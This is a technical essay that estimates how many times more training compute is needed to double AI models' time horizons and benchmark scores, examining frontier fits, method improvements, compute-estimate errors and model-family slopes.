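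The published figures are also inconsistent. The smallest frontier model in the summary statistics has 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, so raising the entry threshold from 10^23 to 10^24 should remove no models. Yet the researchers report that this change lowered the exponent to 0.147, which would raise the multiple from 78 to 112. The $7.8 billion figure is best read as an example of how analysts turn a slope into a budget, and it is weak evidence of what a doubling would cost.

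### The upper edge of attainable scores

Another way to study the frontier is to keep every model in the data and fit a curve to the highest scores at each level of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 new ones. Their aim was to estimate the score a developer can reasonably expect from a given amount of pretraining compute (the compute for the main, initial stage of training) after fine-tuning the model with current methods.

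For each benchmark they estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. Ordinary regression treats misses above and below the line alike, so the curve runs through the middle of the data. Quantile regression uses an unequal penalty. At the 98th percentile, a model one point above the curve counts 49 times as much as a model one point below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it. The curve itself has this form:

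attainable score = floor + height / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ compute)))

The curve's floor and height are free parameters, so it can level off below 100%. If a model already scores more than half of that upper limit, no amount of extra pretraining compute can double its score.

The six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH Level 5, IFEval (following precise instructions), BBH (a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks) and MUSR (reasoning through long stories). At 10^24 FLOP the estimated attainable scores were:

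| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% |
| BBH | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% |
| MUSR | 53.5% |
| GPQA | 42.4% |

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted a curve to each period and checked it against the next. The share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR. Too many newer models scored above the old curve on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. They then tested about 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard, with release dates up to March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best results on most benchmarks, with MATH Level 5 again the main exception.

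Fine-tuning helps most on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks whose curves moved. Before fine-tuning, base models scored far below the curve on both, but close to it on MMLU-Pro. Developers can therefore raise scores on those two benchmarks with work that pretraining compute does not measure. The stability on MMLU-Pro also fits the regression by Mertens and colleagues, in which nearly all the shared progress came early in the sample and almost none in its last period.

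A separate fit in the same study relates the attainable score to a model's parameter count and release date, which gives a rough multiple for a doubling. For the latest models, log-odds on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.47 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count, and a model with 13 billion parameters could reach about 52%. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the score from 26% to 52% takes about 11 times the parameters. This requires about 11 times the compute if the amount of training data stays the same, and about 120 times if the data grow in proportion to the model.

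### Better methods arriving with more compute

Like the plain curve through the MMLU-Pro scores, any fit that ignores improving methods credits compute with their gains. The size of the error follows from a short derivation. Let C be training compute and A the efficiency of the methods, so that C × A is effective compute, and let b be the true exponent:

log(horizon) = constant + b × (log C + log A)

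Suppose log C rises by gC each year and log A by gA. After t years the log of the horizon has risen by b × (gC + gA) × t. An analyst who plots the horizon against compute alone divides that rise by gC × t and gets:

fitted exponent = b × (1 + gA/gC)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If methods improve threefold a year, gC is ln 5, or 1.61, and gA is ln 3, or 1.10. The fitted exponent is then 1.68 times what it should be. Dividing 0.694 by 1.68 gives 0.41. With methods held fixed, each doubling therefore takes about 5.4 times the compute, rather than the apparent 2.7 times.

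Threefold a year is a cautious choice. It roughly matches the gain in effective compute that Mertens and colleagues found between their first and last periods. Ho and colleagues looked only at developers with the most efficient methods and estimated about ninefold a year, with a range from threefold to 40-fold.

| Yearly gain from methods | All models (apparent 2.7×) | Four GPT models (apparent 3.9×) |
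|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.4× | 9.9× |
| 9× | 11× | 25× |
| 40× | 27× | 89× |

Uncertainty about methods therefore matters more than the choice between the two LessWrong lines. The table assumes that every model lies on one path along which compute and methods improve together. This describes a few leading models released over several years fairly well. In a mixed sample, the slope of log A against log C replaces gA/gC and can be much smaller. Recent small models combine good methods with little compute, which weakens the link between the two. Denain gives Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 as examples that beat the older trend.

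So this bias can be larger in a frontier fit covering many years than in a fit to all models. It should be much smaller in a frontier fit covering a few months, because methods have had less time to change. It should also be small in the four stable curves in Zhang and colleagues. If the attainable score at fixed compute hardly changes between periods, improving methods cannot have tilted those curves much.

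### Checking the slope against the calendar

Trends over time give an independent check because they don't require a compute estimate for any particular model. If compute grows fivefold each year and horizons double every 7 months, compute grows by a factor of 5^(7/12), or 2.6, during each doubling, which is close to the 2.7 from the LessWrong fit. If horizons double every 4 months, the factor is 1.7.

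METR's estimates support both speeds. It estimated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which it rounds to 7 months. The estimate was 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161, and 89 days for models since 2024. The next table converts these doubling times into compute, first without adjusting for better methods and then with methods held fixed, assuming a threefold gain from methods each year.

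| Period | Horizon doubles every | Apparent compute per doubling | With methods held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 2.4× | 4.3× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.8× | 2.6× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.5× | 1.9× |

Some of the recent acceleration comes from a change in METR's tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher and Claude Opus 4.5 11% higher. Lowering the earlier models' scores and raising the later ones' makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take.

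ErnestScribbler reworked the human timings and found that the doubling time barely changed, but could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would seem to take less time than an ordinary professional needs, and the doubling time could change.

As another check, Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At its earlier conversion of roughly 5 index points per doubling of the horizon, the horizon doubles every 10 months at the slower pace and every 4.3 months at the faster one, so each doubling takes 3.8 or 1.8 times the compute. The 3.8 is almost the same as the 3.9 from the four GPT models, which all came out before reasoning models.

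That agreement suggests why the two LessWrong lines differ. The wider sample includes DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers trained partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The commenter who named the four GPT models noted that both scored above a line through those four. The all-model line may be steeper because newer methods raised the scores of the models at its upper end, while the effect of compute alone stayed the same.

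Better methods can also extend horizons without more compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone would raise their capability index by about 0.3 units a year. In their conversion, the horizon doubles with each 0.19-unit increase, so it would double about every 7.6 months even if developers stopped increasing compute.

All these checks assume that training compute for the models with the longest horizons grew at the same rate as for frontier models in general. That has become less certain, since GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

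### Narrow ranges and uncertain compute

Limiting a sample to large models narrows its range of compute, which makes the slope harder to estimate. With the same number of models and the same scatter, halving the spread of log compute doubles the slope's standard error. Frontier samples also usually have fewer models. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that its fit was loose partly because METR had mostly tested frontier models, and that compute would probably predict horizons much better across well-proportioned models of all sizes.

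A narrow range also worsens the effect of errors in the compute estimates. Random error in a score makes a slope less certain but does not push it in a particular direction. Random error in compute pulls the slope towards zero, by this factor:

fitted slope / true slope = variance of true log compute / (variance of true log compute + variance of the errors)

Suppose the true horizon exponent is 0.5, so each doubling takes 4 times the compute, and the compute estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. In a sample whose compute spreads over several orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in log₁₀ compute, these errors shrink the estimated exponent to 0.94 of its true value, and the apparent requirement rises slightly to 4.4 times. In a frontier sample with a standard deviation of 0.4, the same errors shrink it to 0.64 of its true value, and the apparent requirement rises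 to 8.7 times.

Compute estimates for closed models could realistically be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 spans a factor of about five, and the available estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by much more. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* uses the same argument in the other direction, arguing that estimates for older and smaller models are worse and so flatten the full-sample line. That is true of poorly documented models, but many small open models have published parameter and token counts, while the largest closed models do not.

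Reinforcement learning also makes a training run's total FLOP a poor description of its method or cost. During this stage the model has to generate long answers, which uses chips inefficiently. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that a large model might use 12% of a chip's arithmetic capacity while generating, compared with the usual 40% in pretraining. Two runs with the same total FLOP could therefore take very different amounts of chip time.

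Errors in the horizon estimates also affect the compute requirement if they grow with capability. METR reports that the confidence interval for a single model's horizon often spans a factor of two in each direction. It also found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. If such a correction grew steadily from zero to 35% across four orders of magnitude of compute, it would cut an exponent of 0.694 to about 0.65, and each doubling of the horizon would require 2.9 times as much compute instead of 2.7. This change is small compared with the effect of improving methods.

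Where a sample begins and ends can change the slope even with perfect data. Fithian found that horizons lengthen easily between 2 and 30 minutes. The GPT line ends with GPT-4, which had only just entered that range, while the wider LessWrong sample includes models that had passed it, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour. This would make the all-model line steeper even if compute had the same effect on ability in both samples.

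### Choosing models by their scores

Some definitions of the frontier depend on the score, which is what the analyst wants to explain. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a common definition of this kind in their study of forecasting methods, in which a model is on the frontier if no model with less compute has a higher score. Their frontier is therefore a series of record scores in order of increasing compute.

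A series of record scores can never fall, so it would still rise if scores were pure chance. Pimpale and colleagues found that their frontier models' scores closely followed straight lines, with an R² above 0.91 for general capability measures against either compute or release date. Part of that close fit comes from selecting only models that set records.

Records also depend on how many models people tried at each level of compute. Suppose the true slope is 0.8 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, and models at equal compute vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If there are 100 models at 10^22 FLOP and 10 models at 10^24 FLOP, the best of the 100 will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for its compute, and the best of the 10 only 1.5. A line through the two best models then has a slope of about 0.56, so going from 20% to 40% appears to take 57 times as much compute,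 when it actually takes 17 times as much.

Far more people modify small open models than large ones. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, versions of Llama 3 8B account for 633 entries over the four periods. A maximum score tends to rise as people add models, but the 98th percentile avoids most of this problem. It also limits the influence of outliers. One modified version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. The researchers did not establish why, but it may have been trained on the test questions or close copies of them. A percentile still describes only the models that people chose to release and test, so the true limit could be higher.

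Keeping only models above a fixed score similarly flattens the relationship between compute and score. A small model passes the cut only if it is unusually good for its compute, while an average large model passes easily. The remaining small models are therefore better than typical small models, so added compute appears to raise scores less than it does.

Pimpale and colleagues also compared compute and release date as predictors of benchmark scores, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method on earlier models and measured its error on later frontier models. When they predicted scores directly, the two did about equally well, with typical errors of 11.9 percentage points from compute and 12.5 from date. When they first predicted a general capability score drawn from several benchmarks, the errors were 10.5 points from compute and 8.2 from date. When they instead used ratings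 from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, the errors were 19.7 points from compute and 9.5 from date. At the frontier, release date reflects changes in both compute and methods, so it can predict scores well but can't be used to estimate the cost of improving them through compute alone.

### Small models trained on unusually much data

Developers often train a small model on more data than would maximize its score for the compute used, because a small model is cheaper to run. Its score then understates what the same compute could have achieved. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,000 per parameter, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

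To correct for this, Pimpale and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would give the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. This can change the slope a lot. Suppose a small model uses 10^24 FLOP but is only as good as a well-proportioned model that uses 3 × 10^23, and a large, well-proportioned model uses 10^25. The large model used 10 times as much compute as the small one, but the corrected gap is a factor of 33. A line fitted against actual compute is therefore too steep, and what looks like 4 times the compute per doubling is really about 8 times.

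Older large models can have the opposite fault. Gopher used too little data for its size, so its compute also overstates its quality. Because Gopher is at the upper end of the range, this flattens the line. A sample that mixes the large models of 2021 with the small models of 2025 can therefore have a slope that is too low. The correction handles both cases as long as the formula holds, but it can't adjust for differences in data quality.

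Training small models on much more data may also explain two results from Zhang and colleagues that seem to conflict. On MATH Level 5, attainable scores rose mainly at high compute and changed little at low compute. Yet the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Both results can be true if the later small models were trained on so much data that they used as much compute as large models.

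### Which way the frontier moves the estimate

Restricting the sample to frontier models raised the compute requirement in the LessWrong data from 2.7 to 3.9 times per doubling of the horizon, but lowered it in the growth-model appendix from 50,535 to 78 times per doubling of an average score. Among the major developers' models that Mertens and colleagues studied, the larger half had a much lower slope than the smaller half, so focusing on large models raised the requirement, as in the LessWrong data.

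Improvements in methods over time make compute look more productive, most of all when the frontier sample covers many years. Errors in the compute figures have the opposite effect, which is strongest when the sample spans a narrow range of compute, and selecting models by their scores usually makes compute look less productive too. Unusually heavy use of data can raise or lower the estimate, depending on which models used it.

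The large drop in the growth-model appendix is harder to explain. The researchers attribute it to better architectures, data and training methods in recent models. Those improvements would raise scores at any given compute, but they would steepen the line only if they helped large models more than small ones. Mixing old and new methods also doesn't seem to explain the low full-sample exponent. If newer models' better methods had been hiding the effect of compute, controlling for release year should have raised the exponent, but it fell from 0.064 to 0.058. The uneven mix of tests remains a likely cause, and it would distort both samples.

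A frontier estimate is therefore not necessarily cautious or optimistic. The 3.9 from the GPT models, for example, is higher than the all-model figure, but it is probably still too low as an estimate of the compute needed without better methods, because OpenAI's methods improved between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

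## Estimates from model families that share one training method

Comparing models within one family isolates the effect of compute better than a regression across many developers. For example, Meta trained the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same text with the same methods. It changed the size of the training run and little else, so analysts don't have to estimate and subtract the effects of release date, data and company skill. The compute figures for open families like this one are also fairly reliable.

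The comparison is still imperfect because families contain few models, and those models may differ in more than size. Some developers train small models on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distilled small models score higher than their own compute would allow, so they flatten the line relating score to compute and make each doubling of the score appear to need more compute.

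### Time horizons in two families

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to estimate how METR's time horizon responds to compute. They fitted this equation to 30 data points:

log(horizon) = constant for each family and benchmark + slope × log(training compute)

The constants allow one family to do better than the other at equal compute, but the fit uses one slope for both. That slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation left after the constants (an R² of 0.906). The other 9.4% came from differences in slope between groups of points and from scatter around each group's line.

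The researchers inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks such as GPQA, so an error in converting scores to minutes would carry over into the slope. They did run the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving those results less weight. The 30 points represent far fewer than 30 models, because a model appears once for each benchmark.

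Horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suspected this was partly due to how Meta divided its compute between model size and data. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, far more than the 8-billion-parameter model needed for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore adjusted each model's compute with the Chinchilla formula, as Pimpale and colleagues did.

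This adjustment widens the compute gap at the lower end of the range. If each model was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the step from 8 to 70 billion parameters took about 9 times the compute, but the formula gives 17 times. The step from 70 to 405 billion changes little, from about 6 times to 5. With adjusted compute, the R² rose to 0.949.

The slope, given only in an appendix, is about 0.454. Ten times the compute therefore makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 2^(1/0.454), or 4.6 times, the compute. This is more than the 2.7 times from the LessWrong line through all models, but not far from the 5.4 times it gives after correcting for methods improving threefold a year. Ten doublings would take about 4.3 million times the compute.

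Some flattening remained after the adjustment. When the researchers let the slope change with compute, the R² rose to 0.972 and the slope declined as compute grew. They call the evidence for a straight line limited because it comes from only two families. If the slope fell from 0.454 to 0.35 at larger scales (a hypothetical figure), each doubling would take 7.2 times the compute instead of 4.6.

### How research compute improves the methods

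A developer with a larger budget would also run more experiments, and those would improve its methods. Whitfill and colleagues built a small model of this process. It starts from two equations, where C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the compute spent on experiments:

horizon = F(A × C)

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the horizon is a smooth function F of effective compute alone. The second equation comes from the economics of innovation. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

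Dividing the second equation by A shows that the methods' growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio approaches a constant. When E^λ grows faster than A^β, the ratio rises and the methods improve faster, until A^β is growing as fast as E^λ. In the long run, the methods' growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. The researchers estimate that, with compute growing as fast as it has, half of any gap between the methods' growth rate and its long-run value closes within months.

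The growth rate of the horizon is the slope, s, times the growth rate of effective compute. If the developer always splits its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, this gives:

horizon growth = s × (1 + λ/β) × research compute growth

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this can happen only if s is also constant, which makes F a power law. The growth rate of horizons is then proportional to that of research compute, so halving one halves the other. The researchers used this result to project how much a slowdown in OpenAI's spending would delay longer horizons.

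The fits to model families test only the claim that s is constant. Whitfill and colleagues point out that other theoretical models would also predict a constant s, so a good fit does not confirm the rest of the theory.

The theory also gives a second, much smaller estimate of the compute needed for a doubling. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so the horizon roughly doubled each time research compute doubled. The researchers estimated that compute from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and had to guess which chips OpenAI used and how fully it used them. The factor of 4.6 from the family fits applies if methods stay the same, while the factor of about two applies to a developer that expands its training runs and experiments together for years and benefits from the better methods that result.

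Whitfill and colleagues also use the slope to estimate how quickly methods improve. If horizons double every seven months, they grow 3.3-fold a year, which at a slope of 0.454 requires effective compute to grow nearly 14-fold a year. Training compute in the METR data grew about fourfold a year. They attribute the remaining growth, about 3.5-fold a year, to better methods, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

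### If research labour matters too

The proportionality depends on the strong assumption, in the second equation, that experimental compute is the only input to better methods. Under this assumption, having more people or AI systems do research would not make methods improve faster. The researchers acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods at an accelerating pace without more compute.

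They also tried a version in which labour and compute can partly replace each other. Using earlier estimates for OpenAI, they gave labour about two thirds of the weight in research and set λ/β at 0.95. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

This version also shows how the assumption could fail. With those figures, an 11-fold increase in research labour would eventually double the horizon without more compute. Hiring would take about five years to supply that labour at 1.6-fold a year, but AI agents might supply it much sooner. Methods could then improve quickly even if compute stopped growing, and the model would overstate the effect of a slowdown. The 4.6-fold figure would still describe the effect of compute with methods held fixed, but developers would need extra compute for fewer of their doublings.

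AI already makes some visible contribution to research. Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress* includes a July 2026 analysis of the people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which they merged code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. Another Epoch AI report from that month argues that even millions of AI researchers might not speed up progress in proportion to their numbers, because someone has to divide the work and combine the results.

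### Three generations of Llama on one scale

Ho and colleagues estimated slopes within families using the capability index that they built from many benchmarks. They wanted to measure algorithmic progress, and for that they first needed to know what compute does on its own. They described each model's capability this way:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the slope and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k within each of three Llama generations, with four models in each. Holding k at that value, they calculated b for other models and measured how fast b rose among frontier models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

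The first three columns of figures below come from the paper. The horizon column uses the paper's formula for turning capability into time horizon. The last two columns use Epoch AI's published benchmark steepnesses, rescaled to match the paper's index.

| Family | Slope k | Δb per year | Yearly gain from methods (95% interval) | Horizon doubled | ARC-AGI, 40% to 80% | WeirdML, 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
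| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) | 2.8× | 7× | 190× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) | 2.6× | 6× | 110× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) | 4.8× | 20× | 2,500× |

The estimated progress in methods depends heavily on the choice of family. With a lower slope, any given improvement in methods is equivalent to more compute, as in the MMLU-Pro data, and here methods also account for more of the observed improvement. Llama 3.1's slope is 40% lower than Llama 2's, and using it raises the estimated yearly gain from methods from 4-fold to 20-fold. The average slope of 0.168 gives about 6-fold.

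For Llama 3.1, each horizon doubling takes an estimated 4.8 times as much compute, close to the 4.6 times estimated by Whitfill and colleagues. The two estimates are not independent, since Llama 3.1 is one of the two model families Whitfill and colleagues used. The older generations require noticeably less compute per doubling.

Ho and colleagues could not explain the low Llama 3.1 slope. As far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller models, so they kept the result but trusted it less. The large amount of data used to train the small models doesn't explain the low slope either. The same adjustment as before widens the compute gap between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models from about 50-fold to 90-fold, which lowers the slope further, to about 0.105, and raises the compute multiplier needed to double the horizon to about 6. For Llama 2, the adjustment changes almost nothing.

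Additional compute may improve models less when they are already strong. That would fit the flattening in the horizon data and the low slope that Mertens and colleagues found among the larger models of major developers. But each Llama slope is estimated from four models, and the newest generation also differs from the others in its data and later training.

When Ho and colleagues added distilled models to their data, they had enough models to fit a slope for Qwen 2.5. The slope was 0.15, which means that each doubling of the horizon takes 3.5 times the compute. Ho and colleagues treated this family as affected by distillation, whereas Whitfill and colleagues chose it partly because they thought it involved little distillation. If Alibaba did distil the small models, the true slope is higher, and a doubling takes less compute than either study's Qwen results suggest.

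### Gains that grow with scale

Both groups treat better methods as a multiplier that is the same for small and large training runs. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, such an improvement shifts the whole line sideways. Other improvements help large runs more than small ones and make the line steeper. Ho and colleagues note this possibility but did not have enough data to test it.

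In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of different designs, including the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, and a modern version of the Transformer, which replaced it. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each design, the researchers fitted a power law to the loss above its estimated floor.

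The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Reducing the loss above the floor by 20% therefore takes about 28 times the compute with an LSTM and 11 times with a Transformer. The Transformer's compute advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Undoing four later improvements to the Transformer left the exponent almost unchanged, at 0.089.

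Gundlach and colleagues then extended these lines to 2023 compute levels and estimated a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas could therefore come from these two, whose benefits grew as developers spent more on compute.

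The evidence from the experiments is much stronger for different designs having different slopes than for the 3,360-fold total. Epoch AI objects that the total requires "heroically extrapolating" over about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even with the lines anchored to the measured results. Epoch AI also thinks that better data explains much of the progress, particularly over a year when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. The experiments used the same data for every design, so they do not measure the effect of better data.

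If gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older models analysts use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the model for each token. As developers train these models with more compute each year, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. If they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers does not rise.

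### What this means for a family's slope

A family's slope already includes any scale-dependent gains from its own methods, across the range of model sizes the developer trained. It is harder to apply to a frontier model that uses other methods or far more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts yields a 1.1-fold efficiency gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute would count as about a 13-fold increase. The slope of 0.454 would become about 0.505, and doubling the horizon would take 4 times as much compute instead of 4.6 times.

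A change as large as the one from LSTMs to Transformers would raise the slope by about 39% and lower the compute needed for a doubling to a factor of 3, assuming that horizons follow loss in the same way for both designs. Scale-dependent methods could therefore make a doubling take considerably less compute than the Llama and Qwen fits suggest, but getting below a factor of 3 would take a very large change in design.

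The gains from mixture-of-experts may be larger than in Davidson's example. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both estimates, the gain rises with compute. The article also cites evidence that data filtering helped small training runs but hurt large ones, so a slope estimated from small models trained on heavily filtered data could be too high for frontier models.

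Released models provide only weak evidence that slopes rise over time. The increase that Mertens and colleagues found between periods was within the margin of error, and the newest Llama generation has the lowest slope of the Llama models. Neither comparison provides much evidence about the change from LSTMs to Transformers, which happened years before any of these models.

The correction for improving methods also changes because efficiency gains depend on scale. Using an earlier version of the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew with the frontier, but only every 13 months, or about 1.9-fold a year, when compute was held at 10^18 FLOP. If the correction to the LessWrong line uses this slower rate instead of threefold a year, the compute needed per doubling falls from 5.4 times to 4.0 times, because some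 of the gain credited to new methods would have come from using more compute with old ones.

Davidson argues that this overstatement is small if developers measure progress over short periods. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next. Matching the second model with the first year's methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear to give a 3.3-fold gain. At the first year's scale, they give a 2.5-fold gain. The difference is much smaller than in a comparison that spans a decade, because compute has grown only threefold.

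Davidson's main concern is whether AI researchers could keep improving AI with a fixed amount of compute, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues excluded by assumption. Methods that help only in larger training runs make this less likely. But if developers' own measurements already come close to holding compute fixed, they need only a small downward correction, and Davidson concludes that this scale-dependence is probably not a significant obstacle.

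Researchers also disagree about whether such methods are hard to find without large training runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argued that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter replied that the three largest advances on the paper's list had all started at very small scale. Both could be right about the Transformer, which already beat the LSTM in tiny models but had a much larger advantage in bigger ones.

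Reinforcement learning is the most important untested case. A model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward it for correct answers, so the method may do little for small models and much more for large ones. Forethought considers this likely but found no conclusive measurements. The Llama and Qwen models in these fits came out before developers widely used reinforcement learning to teach long chains of reasoning, so their slopes don't measure how much more a larger model gains from it.

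## Developers' own records and the effect of compute used at answer time

OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their competitors keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess the figures for most of the leading models in these fits. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their records. Neither gave a compute figure for each model, which a new fit would need, but Anthropic's statements suggest that many of the guesses were too high. The records also cover models whose scores differ widely even though their pretraining was about equally good.

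### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling paper, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's Chinese report on the article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

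The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post pointed out that the word "most" leaves open whether Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, growth at that rate would bring it to about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP by March 2026. That is at least 26 times the compute of any Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

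The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how much of this progress compute can explain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists a score of 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model of 2025, and 128 for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a Claude model below 10^26 FLOP scored above 154 in 2026, it was at least 26 points ahead of Llama with at most 2.6 times the compute. Those 26 points equal about five doublings of the time horizon, at roughly 5 points per doubling. The extra compute would account for only about 0.6 of a doubling if each doubling takes 4.6 times the compute, as estimated from model families. Better methods and data, reinforcement learning and longer answers would have to account for the rest.

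Anthropic's figures may not apply to other developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. Other developers also differ widely in efficiency. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP.

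### How an overestimate changes a fit

Random errors in compute flatten a line, but an overestimate that applies to many models at once can have a different effect, or none. Suppose the horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of true compute, C, with slope b, and an analyst records k × C for every model:

log(horizon) = constant + b × log C = (constant − b × log k) + b × log(k × C)

The line moves sideways but keeps its slope, so the compute multiple for a doubling is still correct. However, an analyst who multiplies a recorded figure by that multiple gets a run that is k times too large, and so overestimates the cost.

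If the overestimate grows with release date, the slope changes as well. Let log C rise by g each year and the logarithm of the overestimate by r. The recorded compute then rises by g + r, and the analyst finds:

fitted slope = b × g / (g + r)

In the invented example below, true compute grows 30-fold over three years and the true slope is 0.5. All errors change at a steady rate, so the models still lie exactly on a line, and the errors can't be detected from how well the line fits.

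| Error in the recorded compute | Recorded growth | Fitted slope | Apparent compute per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30× | 0.50 | 4.0× |
| Every figure 3× too high | 30× | 0.50 | 4.0× |
| Overestimate grows from none to 3× | 90× | 0.38 | 6.3× |
| Overestimate grows from none to 10× | 300× | 0.30 | 10× |
| Overestimate shrinks from 3× to none | 10× | 0.74 | 2.6× |

Anthropic has not published enough to show which row is closest to the truth, but a growing overestimate is plausible. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute has risen about fourfold a year. If the compute used in single training runs grew more slowly, an analyst who assumed it kept pace with spending would overestimate each new model's training compute by more than the last.

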